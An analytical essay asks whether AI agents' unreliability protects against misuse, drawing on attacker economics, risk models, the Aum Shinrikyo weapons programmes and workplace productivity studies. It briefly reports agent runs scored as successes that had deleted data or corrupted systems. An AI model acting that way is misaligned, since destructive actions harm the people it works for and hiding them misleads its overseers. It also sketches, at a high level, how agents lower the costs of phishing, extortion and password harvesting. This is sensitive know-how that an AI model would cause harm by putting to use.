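When attacking everyone isn't profitable, an attacker has to select targets, which gets much harder as good targets become rarer. Herley considers an attacker who can tell a good target from a bad one 90% of the time and gains nine times the cost of an attack from each good one. If 10% of the population are good targets, the most profitable plan reaches 81.8% of them. If only 1% are, it reaches 34% of them. A tenfold fall in the number of good targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

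Small attackers can also run out of money before they succeed. If one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each costs $20, an attacker with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. Such an attacker can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan. A cost of $20 per attempt is realistic for AI agents. lucavauda reports in *Failure got cheap* that Anthropic spent just under $20,000 on about 1,000 runs in which its model found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD.

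### Why many possible attacks never happen

Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley's *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) tries to explain why most people get through the year without being robbed online, even though attackers seem to need so little reliability. An attacker who goes after millions of people needs the attack to be profitable on average, so it isn't enough that it sometimes works. Some people use their dog's name as their bank password, for example, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. Many attacks are therefore unprofitable overall, even though plenty of profitable targets exist.

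In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that most assets escape harm because nobody targets them. Attackers can reach millions of people cheaply only with attacks that need almost no work per victim, and few attacks are like that.

Herley also shows why an easy check can mislead an attacker. A thief can confirm that a password opens a bank account and still be unable to keep the money. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive a stolen transfer and send the money on in a form that can't be reversed. A mule is usable only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. In the break-even formula, V therefore has to be the amount the attacker keeps, and C has to include the cost of getting the money out.

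Studies of real attacks support the general point. Allodi and Massacci reasoned that exploits are expensive to develop, so mass attackers would use just one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to exploit new ones. A large dataset of attacks matched these predictions and showed that attackers ignored most of the flaws they could have used.

These explanations all depend on costs that AI agents could reduce. Carlini and colleagues make this argument directly, using an equation that they adapted from earlier research on the economics of cybercrime:

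value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

Only software with many users is worth attacking when a skilled person has to do the work. If a model can do the work cheaply, it also becomes worthwhile to attack software with a few thousand users, which is usually less well protected. Agents could also do work on each victim that Herley thought too expensive, such as reading someone's email to find out what they would pay to keep secret. In the scam example, if an agent handled the correspondence for pennies, the scammer would lose little money on people who reply but never pay, and so could tell a more believable story to more people.

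Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. A conventional scanning tool found a little over 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were passwords. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of the items it flagged were correct. The model was better at avoiding false leads, which is the skill Herley expected attackers to lack.

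It also cost much more, at $60 to $100 compared with $1.50. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the extra cost was worthwhile if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They admitted that some of their attacks were still too expensive to use widely, but they expected falling prices to change this.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype that used a language model to run an extortion attack from start to finish, with about $0.70 worth of GPT-5 per run. It argues that this low price makes small victims worth attacking. The $0.70 doesn't cover collecting or laundering the ransom, and AI's effect on those costs is less obvious. Cheap agents remove most of the cost of an attack on a blockchain, where the stolen money arrives immediately, but in bank fraud they may just produce more stolen passwords than the money mules can handle.

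Defenders can also raise the break-even rate. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) works out when an attacker who is looking for a flaw should give up. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds flaws and μ the rate at which the defender repairs them. The attacker's best choice is to stop searching once:

mμ ≥ vr / c_A

Here v is the value of the flaw to the attacker, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c_A is the cost of searching. If agents cut the attacker's cost to a tenth, the right-hand side grows tenfold. The defender could offset this by both finding and repairing flaws about 3.2 times as fast. That is plausible for a large software company with its own agents, but much less plausible for the niche programs that Carlini and colleagues worry about.

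### Success rates in a risk model

Risk modellers have a standard way to combine these considerations. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimate the expected damage per year from a type of attack by multiplying four factors:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

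Single-attempt reliability affects the third factor most directly. Someone who infers low risk from unreliable agents assumes that the other three factors don't rise enough to make up for the unreliability.

A hypothetical example shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose that 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 20% of the attempts succeed, and each success does $50,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Now suppose that the groups switch to agents that succeed only 10% of the time. If nothing else changes, the harm falls to $5 million. If the agents also let each group make ten times as many attempts, the harm rises to $50 million. If those attempts all target small victims, and each success does only $5,000 of damage, the harm is $5 million again.

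Murray and colleagues built models like this for nine types of attack. They first estimated each factor for attacks without AI, using past cases and reports on criminal groups. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems got better at two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. For one type of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. To cover all nine types of attack, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts.

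In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available at the time raised the expected harm. All four factors contributed, and none was consistently the main cause. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, which is sensible because most of them come from experts simulated by language models. These simulated experts also tended to give lower estimates than the human experts for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage.

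The human experts disagreed much more about those quantities than about the chance of success. Some of this is inevitable, because a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attempts can grow a thousandfold. But the disagreement is a problem for both sides. The reassuring view relies on the success rate, which is the easiest factor to measure but is of little use for judging risk without the others. The alarming view relies on large increases in attempts and attackers, which nobody can estimate well, and it isn't very convincing for harms that attackers can attempt only a few times.

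## The case that it depends on how much competent execution the harm needs

Extra attempts can make up for a low success rate, but not every attacker gets them. A scammer can send millions of emails, while someone who wants to disable a particular power station may get only one or two chances. On the conditional view, agents' unreliability protects people from a harm when an attacker can't succeed by trying many times. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* applies this view to biological weapons, arguing that AI's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and on what the people involved can already do.

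### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose an attack takes ten steps, each step depends on the one before, and an agent has a 50% chance of getting a step right on any one try. With one try per step, the agent completes the attack about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). If the attacker can check each step and the agent can try it up to five times, the success rate rises to about 73%, or (1 − 0.5^5)^10, even though the agent is no more reliable on any one try.

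The same kind of multiplication is the basis of Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned. In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks. A worker's skill at a task, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's efforts on average. The expected value of the product is then proportional to:

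q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If one q is close to zero, the product is nearly worthless however well everyone else works. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality within a chain, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones. Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, adds a second kind of job, in which two mediocre workers get as much done as one excellent worker. The conditional view divides harms in much the same way. A thousand incompetent agents can replace one competent agent at sending scam emails, but probably not at running a secret laboratory.

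Real agents follow this arithmetic only roughly. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested 36 combinations of model and task at different task lengths. In 28 of them, success fell geometrically, as it would if every step carried the same risk of failure. In the other eight, it dropped suddenly, and strong models stayed close to perfect until the task reached a critical length.

The pattern is less clear on METR's software tasks. Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task. If so, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that they were between a quarter and a sixth as long. Ord has since concluded that the risk declines as a task goes on. Zhao, in *Within-task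 hazards of AI agents* (2026), shows that the curve of success against task length can't establish this decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, could produce the same curve. Under either explanation, agents will complete some long attacks more often than multiplying a fixed success rate per step would suggest.

But retries probably help less than the 73% suggests. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent. An agent that fails at a step is therefore likely to fail again, unless it learns something from the failure.

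### Six conditions

Getting from 0.1% to 73% requires an attacker who can see that a step has failed, can afford to repeat it, can return to where they were before the mistake, and can do all this without being stopped. The conditions under which unreliability is good evidence of low risk are mostly the ways in which these assumptions break down:

1. The harm takes many dependent steps. To rob a bank through its payment system, an attacker has to enter the network, find the system, gain the authority to make transfers, send them, and move the money out of the bank's reach. An agent that does everything except the last step perfectly earns nothing.

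2. No cheap check shows whether a step worked. In work on a biological weapon, AI-generated instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert couldn't identify, according to Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. The novice then carries the error into later steps and doesn't know which one to repeat.

3. The materials are costly or scarce. A group with enough uranium for one nuclear bomb gets one try, however many designs its agent can produce.

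4. Errors can't be undone. Some criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them. If the agent destroys the files by mistake, the company has much less reason to pay, and trying again won't bring them back.

5. The attacker has to stay unnoticed for a long time. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year risks discovery with every clumsy command. Extra tries help the spy get further in, but they also give the ministry more chances to notice.

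6. No skilled person is available to repair the agent's mistakes. A beginner whose agent writes broken malware may be stuck, as many were on the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, while an experienced programmer might fix the same code in minutes.

Tests of agents in ordinary work suggest that feedback and irreversible errors matter a great deal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and classified 6,967 mistakes. After a first mistake, agents often failed to recover and rarely caught the error themselves. Recovery depended on the task and the feedback it gave them, not on the software framework around the model. Some runs that counted as successes had deleted data or corrupted systems.

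Unreliability can offer protection even when a harm doesn't meet all six conditions. A long chain of steps makes failure likely, and each of the other conditions removes a way to recover from it. But a long chain offers little protection if every step is easy to check and repeat. And if an attack takes only one step and the attacker gets only one try, the chance of success is the agent's reliability on a single attempt, which may be quite high.

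The table applies the conditions to four harms. The entries are rough judgements about a typical case of each.

| Condition | Phishing | Data theft for extortion | Long covert sabotage | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many dependent steps | No | Some | Yes | Yes |
| No cheap check | No | No | Often | Often |
| Costly or scarce materials | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Errors that can't be undone | Rarely | Sometimes | Often | Often |
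| Long need to stay unnoticed | No | Sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Skilled helpers hard to find | No | No | Often | Yes |
| Protection from agents' unreliability | Little | Some | A good deal | A good deal |

Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords or other access, meets almost none of the conditions. The attacker loses almost nothing when a message is bad, and can check whether a password works by logging in with it.

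Data theft for extortion is harder to classify. The attacker has to get in, find something worth stealing and copy it out, and each step depends on the one before. But the attacker can usually tell at once whether a command worked, and can move on to another company if they get stuck.

Sabotage is different if the attacker wants to spoil one factory's output for months without anyone realising why. That factory may be the only suitable target, and the attacker may not be able to see whether its products are getting worse. Practising on a copy of the machinery would help, but one could be expensive.

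An attacker who insists on a particular victim faces more of these conditions. A phisher who needs a specific finance director's password may have only a few tries before the director reports the messages. Data theft from one named company is also closer to sabotage than it appears in the table.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued both biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. We can use its history to test the claim that some harms need much more competent execution than others, but not to judge how well AI agents would carry them out, because the cult had none.

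Much of what we know about the programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), for which Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult in a project led by former US Navy Secretary Richard Danzig. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) draws on this research. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had studied veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor.

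In 1990 the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, an extremely potent bacterial poison, and produced an estimated 450 tons of liquid. Mice exposed to the liquid showed no ill effects, and neither did a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned. The cult sprayed it from trucks anyway, near targets that included two US naval bases and the Japanese parliament, and apparently harmed nobody. In 1993 another attempt with botulinum toxin failed. The cult also made and released 10 to 20 tons of liquid containing anthrax bacteria that year, again without any known human casualties.

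Kremer's assumption that quantity can't replace quality fits this case well. Bleek thinks the cult most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium, in which case ten times as much liquid would have been just as harmless. Bleek also thinks a group that solved that problem would probably have failed at a later step, such as growing or spreading the bacteria.

Testing on mice gave the cult an easy way to check its product, but it didn't act on the result. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that senior members embellished the progress of their projects to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, so news of failures may not have spread far. Even a group that believed the result would still have had to find out why the product was harmless. Bleek calls the causes "somewhat ambiguous" even after years of research.

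The need to stay hidden also delayed the cult. Danzig's team described the Japanese police as "remarkably lax", but when police arrested three of the cult's leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It didn't return to biological weapons until 1992.

The cult's work with the nerve agent sarin also went badly at first. One early attack failed and contaminated the attackers, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The cult never quite finished its large sarin plant. But it still killed eight people and injured about 140 in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994. In March 1995 it killed 13 and injured more than 5,800 on the Tokyo subway, according to *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice.

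Money, staff and repeated attempts did not make up for poor execution in the biological programme, as the conditional view predicts. But poor execution was enough for mass murder with sarin. Kremer's q allows for this because it measures how much of a product's value survives a mistake, and some products keep much of their value even when made badly. A sarin attack can fall far short of its planners' hopes and still kill people, whereas 450 tons of the wrong liquid did nothing. Applying the conditional view therefore requires estimating how much harm a botched attempt would do, as well as how likely a perfect one is.

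The two programmes are hard to compare directly, though. Danzig said that trained people can make chemical weapons by following a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". He also pointed out that the cult's lead biologist specialised in viruses and had little experience with bacteria. The biological programme may therefore have failed partly because it had the wrong staff.

The cult was also unusually badly run. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) blame fantastical thinking, ideology and capricious leadership for the setbacks in its chemical and nuclear projects. Other groups may do better. *Comparative analysis of VNSA complex engineering efforts*, which compares case studies of violent non-state actors, concludes that at least some are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering" while in hiding.

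Aum also shows that an attacker who fails at one harm can switch to another. The cult worked on chemical weapons alongside its biological programme and eventually in place of it. Olvera writes in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* that people who want to cause harm tend to choose the tool most likely to work, usually a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. So even if an agent's unreliability makes a biological attack very unlikely, the same group may still be dangerous. Bleek therefore treats failed attacks as a warning that the group may try again and succeed.

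### If a skilled person repairs the mistakes

The main objection to the conditional view is that a competent human can supply the reliability an agent lacks. If an agent can do seven of ten steps and an expert does the other three, the agent's weakness at those three protects nobody. Bengio and colleagues noted that attackers already tend to work with AI this way.

Economic models of automation strengthen this objection. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb consider a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of an O-ring process. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the rest. An agent that can do only the easy parts of an attack could therefore improve the hard parts too, by giving the expert more time for them.

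How much an attacker gains will depend on where in the task the steps the agent can do come. Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that AI saves more work when the steps it can do are consecutive, because it can then do them as one block. If they are scattered, a person has to keep taking over.

Attackers can also save their expert for the steps where a mistake would waste the most work. Kremer describes how Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In Kremer's model, the best workers do the last stages because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. An attacker with one expert and many agents could assign the agents the early stages, where failures waste little, and give the expert only the attempts that succeed.

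Software can sometimes supply the reliability instead. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used language models to solve a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, that takes more than a million moves. Models working alone had gone wrong within a few hundred moves. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to several separate agents and accepted an answer once it led every other answer by a set number of votes. This needs no outside check as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one.

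This is a serious problem for inferring low risk from the error rate of a model working alone. But Meyerson and colleagues took the division of the task into steps as given, and nobody was trying to stop the agents. An attacker inside an unfamiliar network has to work out the steps, possibly while defenders are responding. Voting can help choose the next laboratory experiment, but someone still has to run it to learn the result.

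Defenders of the conditional view can reply that few people have the expertise needed for the harms that meet most of the conditions. Olvera asked two specialists how many Americans have the resources to misuse the genomes of viruses. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 people in universities, not counting the private sector. Michael Montague also excluded people without the equipment, specialised knowledge or long unsupervised access to a laboratory, and estimated 40 to 70. These estimates differ by a factor of about 100, so we can't infer much from them about how scarce the experts are.

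Few of these people are likely to want to attack anyone. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks remain extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedical science every year. But an attack might need only one willing biologist.

An expert who can repair all of an agent's mistakes could perhaps have caused the harm without it, in which case the agent mainly saves time. Saving time may not matter much to someone planning a single biological attack, but it matters far more to a criminal hacker, who can use the time to attack more companies. People with hacking skills are also much easier to find than biologists who are willing to kill, so the reply does little to weaken the objection in the case of data theft.

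It's also weaker for states, which can employ the experts they need. Putting that expertise to use may still be slow, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley shows with the Soviet anthrax weapon. The Russian institute that designed the weapon sent samples and extensive written instructions to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there couldn't make it work. A team from the institute had to work alongside them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years, for a total of five. A state's scientists could probably correct an agent's faulty instructions, but they would still have to do much of this slow laboratory work.

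## Whether productivity studies measure what an attacker needs

The best-known evidence that AI disappoints at work is METR's 2025 trial with programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The result is now out of date, because the programmers used the tools available from February to June 2025, mostly the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. But the reasons for the result still help show which obstacles at work would also hold back an attacker.

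### The METR trials

Sixteen developers did 246 tasks for open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and a random draw then decided whether they could use AI for each one. Because the draw came after the list, developers could not make themselves look more productive with AI by splitting a task in two.

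Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. People can be wrong about whether AI makes them faster even after many hours of using it, so a hacker's claims about how much AI helps are also weak evidence.

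Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers expected too much of AI.
- They knew the code so well that AI had little to add.
- The projects were large and complex.
- AI's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.
- AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

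They warn against relying on any one of these explanations, because the trial was too small to test each cause separately.

Familiarity with the code is the cause that applies least to attackers. An intruder is usually seeing the victim's network for the first time, and Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with a substantial speedup for people working in unfamiliar code. Complexity and missing knowledge could well hold an attacker back, since a company's network is also large and nobody explains it to an intruder. Unreliable output also wastes an attacker's time, but less of it if running an exploit is enough to show whether it works.

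The projects also had quality standards that attackers can partly ignore. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working on its own, could often write the core of what a task required, but typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. An exploit doesn't need documentation, but it may have to get past security software, which Hutchins pointed out tends to catch the common methods that language models usually rely on.

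METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reported data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In the table, a minus sign means tasks took less time with AI.

| Participants | Number | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
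| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so the second trial did not clearly show a benefit either. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of which developers stayed away and which tasks the participants left out. In a METR survey, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR thinks that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour made this worse.

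If developers withhold tasks that AI would speed up, a trial understates how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps, the trial finds a saving of one hour in eight, or 12.5%. If the developer withholds all four, it finds no saving.

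Another problem was that one developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

So the second trial may have found little benefit partly because AI had become too useful for some people to give up. This doesn't prove a large gain, since the developers in the original trial also felt faster when they were slower. But a trial can miss a real benefit in this way, which matters to anyone who uses such trials to judge how dangerous agents are.

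### More code and not much more software

A longer study avoids the problem of persuading people to work without AI. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared how many pull requests, or proposed changes to shared code, each developer made before and after starting to use AI. Colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed in the same months showed what would probably have happened anyway.

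Output did not double until the tenth month after the order. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with use, approaching double after roughly nine months. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the increase. The added pull requests were larger, so splitting work into smaller pieces doesn't explain the increase. The share of changes the company later reversed stayed flat.

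He and colleagues can't say exactly how large AI's effect was because developers chose when to start using it and how much. They also consider the company unusually favourable, since it paid for AI tools without limiting their use. Still, the slow growth suggests that a trial lasting a few weeks could miss most of what people eventually gain. Attackers also have to learn to use these tools. Someone who tries an agent for a weekend may well give up, like the beginners on the criminal forums, while a group that keeps at it for a year gets much more out of the same tool.

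The gain was mostly in newer code, with very little in the company's older code. This might protect some victims, because intruders also run into old, undocumented systems. But a developer who changes an old program has to keep the rest of it working, while an attacker may need to find only one flaw.

The extra code also needed review. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, automated review soon covered more of them than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The need for review therefore explains some of the gap between what agents can write and what firms gain from it, but it hardly slows attackers, who don't need a colleague's approval to run an exploit.

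Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). A firm releasing software has to decide what belongs in it, test that the parts work together and support the people who use it. A hacker who writes a tool for one break-in can skip nearly all of this. But criminals who sell their tools need customers just as firms do, and some of the forum users' AI-assisted projects failed for lack of them.

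If firms review agents' work less, their results will become better evidence about attackers. A firm that releases an agent's work unread is in much the same position as an attacker who does so, except that the firm still bears the consequences of mistakes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Somebody other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes without traces of AI. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, though this gap disappears in an analysis that weights the changes by contributor. Among "fleet operators", a group of the most automated contributors, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

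OpenAI's figures come closer to measuring what agents can do without help. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring model training to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An average like this could easily mislead someone who wanted to know about hacking, because the success rate for hacking might be near either end of the range.

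Those results also come from a rich company, where the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Cost may hold back criminals on the forums, but a state's intelligence service could afford it. OpenAI also counted only tasks that agents completed unaided, so its results leave out unfinished work that a skilled person could have repaired. Many attackers already use AI this way, repairing the work it leaves unfinished.

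### What a paying client accepts

Programming is unusual because automatic tests can check much of the work. The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. Epoch AI describes it as 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. An agent succeeds on a project only if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

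When Mazeika (2025) and 46 co-authors introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The best score had risen to 15.8% by mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic's newest public model has since reached 41.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives these scores for current models:

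| Model | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |

Anyone reassured by the 2.5% in late 2025 should have been much less reassured a year later. That figure also came from a demanding standard. One project required a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make a good-looking picture, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A client couldn't build the bathroom from that work, but it would be enough for a fraudster advertising a flat that doesn't exist, who needs only the picture.

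Checking the work was also difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace the human ones and adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on older models. It then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, while the human judges gave them 6.3% and 8.3%. To catch the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at its geometry, and agents are still bad at using such programs. A client therefore needs to pay a person to check each result.

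The projects were worth more than $140,000 in total, or about $583 each, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. By a rough calculation, a client would need a success rate of about 26% to break even if every attempt cost the full $150 and a failure did no further damage. If checking each result cost another $100, the client would need about 43%, which is slightly above even Fable 5.2's score. So a client could sensibly turn down an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, mostly because of the cost of checking.

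Some evidence from freelance work also complicates the conditional view. Models did no worse on projects that had taken a professional longer. They failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes. The hours an attack would take a person are therefore a poor guide to whether unreliable agents can carry it out. That should depend on how many steps rely on each other and whether the attacker can recover from a mistake.

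High scores can also make agents look better than they are. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job. Hong (2026) found evidence of this in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capability.

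This limitation carries over to attackers better than most of the others. Either a person or the unaided agent has to choose the target and work out what a useful result would be, because nobody gives an intruder a written brief with all the files attached. But an attacker who picks a small, well-defined piece of the work, such as testing one program for flaws, gives the agent a task much closer to a freelance project than to a job at Epoch.

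### Slow adoption

Adoption figures are weaker evidence about ability, because firms have many reasons not to use a machine that works. Robots are an extreme example. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks, and if prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The number of firms using robots would therefore greatly understate what robots can do.

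Evidence on AI adoption is also mixed. Research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that workplace use of AI falls short of the industry's claims, as Potts (2026) reports in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren't Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that about 53% of the population took up generative AI in its first three years on the mass market, which means it spread faster than personal computers or the internet. Both findings can be true, because a person can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while a firm may first have to consult its lawyers and reorganise the work.

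A lone hacker resembles the person with the chatbot more than the firm, and has no lawyers or procurement department to delay adopting agents. Yet on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, criminals took up Claude at about the same time as legitimate industry. Perhaps the tools weren't good enough until then. If so, the timing of firms' adoption is more informative about attackers than the robot example suggests.

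### When accuracy improves and consistency doesn't

Many firms need an agent to succeed nearly every time, so they can go on rejecting agents whose average success rate has risen a lot. To study this gap, Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats the same task. If p is the share of tries at a task that succeed, their measure is:

consistency = the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

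An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time at every task. Suppose an old agent succeeds in 10% of tries at every task and a new one succeeds in 50%, with each try independent of the others. The new agent scores 0, lower than the old one, even though it succeeds five times as often.

| Measure | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
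| Average success rate | 10% | 50% |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0 |
| Chance of at least one success in five tries (pass@5) | 41% | 97% |
| Chance of five successes in five tries (pass^5) | 0.001% | 3% |

The new agent is five times as accurate as the old one and much less consistent. A firm that needs five correct results in a row would reject both agents, so its productivity figures would show no progress. An attacker who needs only one success in five tries could easily have failed with the old agent but would almost certainly succeed with the new one.

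Rabanser and colleagues found a milder version of this in real agents. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model tried 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and handling files, and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, with five attempts at each task. Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which also covers abilities such as coping with technical faults, rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the general tasks.

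Consistency stayed low for all the models, so pass@k and pass^k diverged. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so their results vary more from one try to the next. That variety helps someone who can keep trying.

Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. This is a serious fault in a customer service agent, because the firm can't control how customers phrase their requests. But an attacker can reword a failed request as often as necessary and keep whichever version works.

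However, inconsistency doesn't guarantee that retries will help with an attack. Zhao noted that on METR's software tasks, most sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed. Rabanser and colleagues used only harmless tasks, and nobody was trying to stop the agent. Their results show that firms can see little improvement while pass@k rises, but not how much pass@k has risen for hacking.

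They recommend requiring more reliability from agents that work more independently. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. They think programmers adopted AI widely despite its errors because a person checks the code before it takes effect. The same reasoning applies to a hacker who supervises an agent, so the disappointing results of agents that work alone in customer service are weak evidence about supervised attacks.

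### How far a disappointing trial should change anyone's mind

Likelihood ratios can express how much all this weakens the inference from poor results at work to low misuse risk. Suppose agents add either a little to the harm attackers can do (low danger) or a lot (high danger). Call a trial null if it finds that AI doesn't help people with legitimate work. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a null trial if danger is low, divided by the chance of one if danger is high. After a null trial, someone should multiply their earlier odds of low danger by this ratio to get their new odds.

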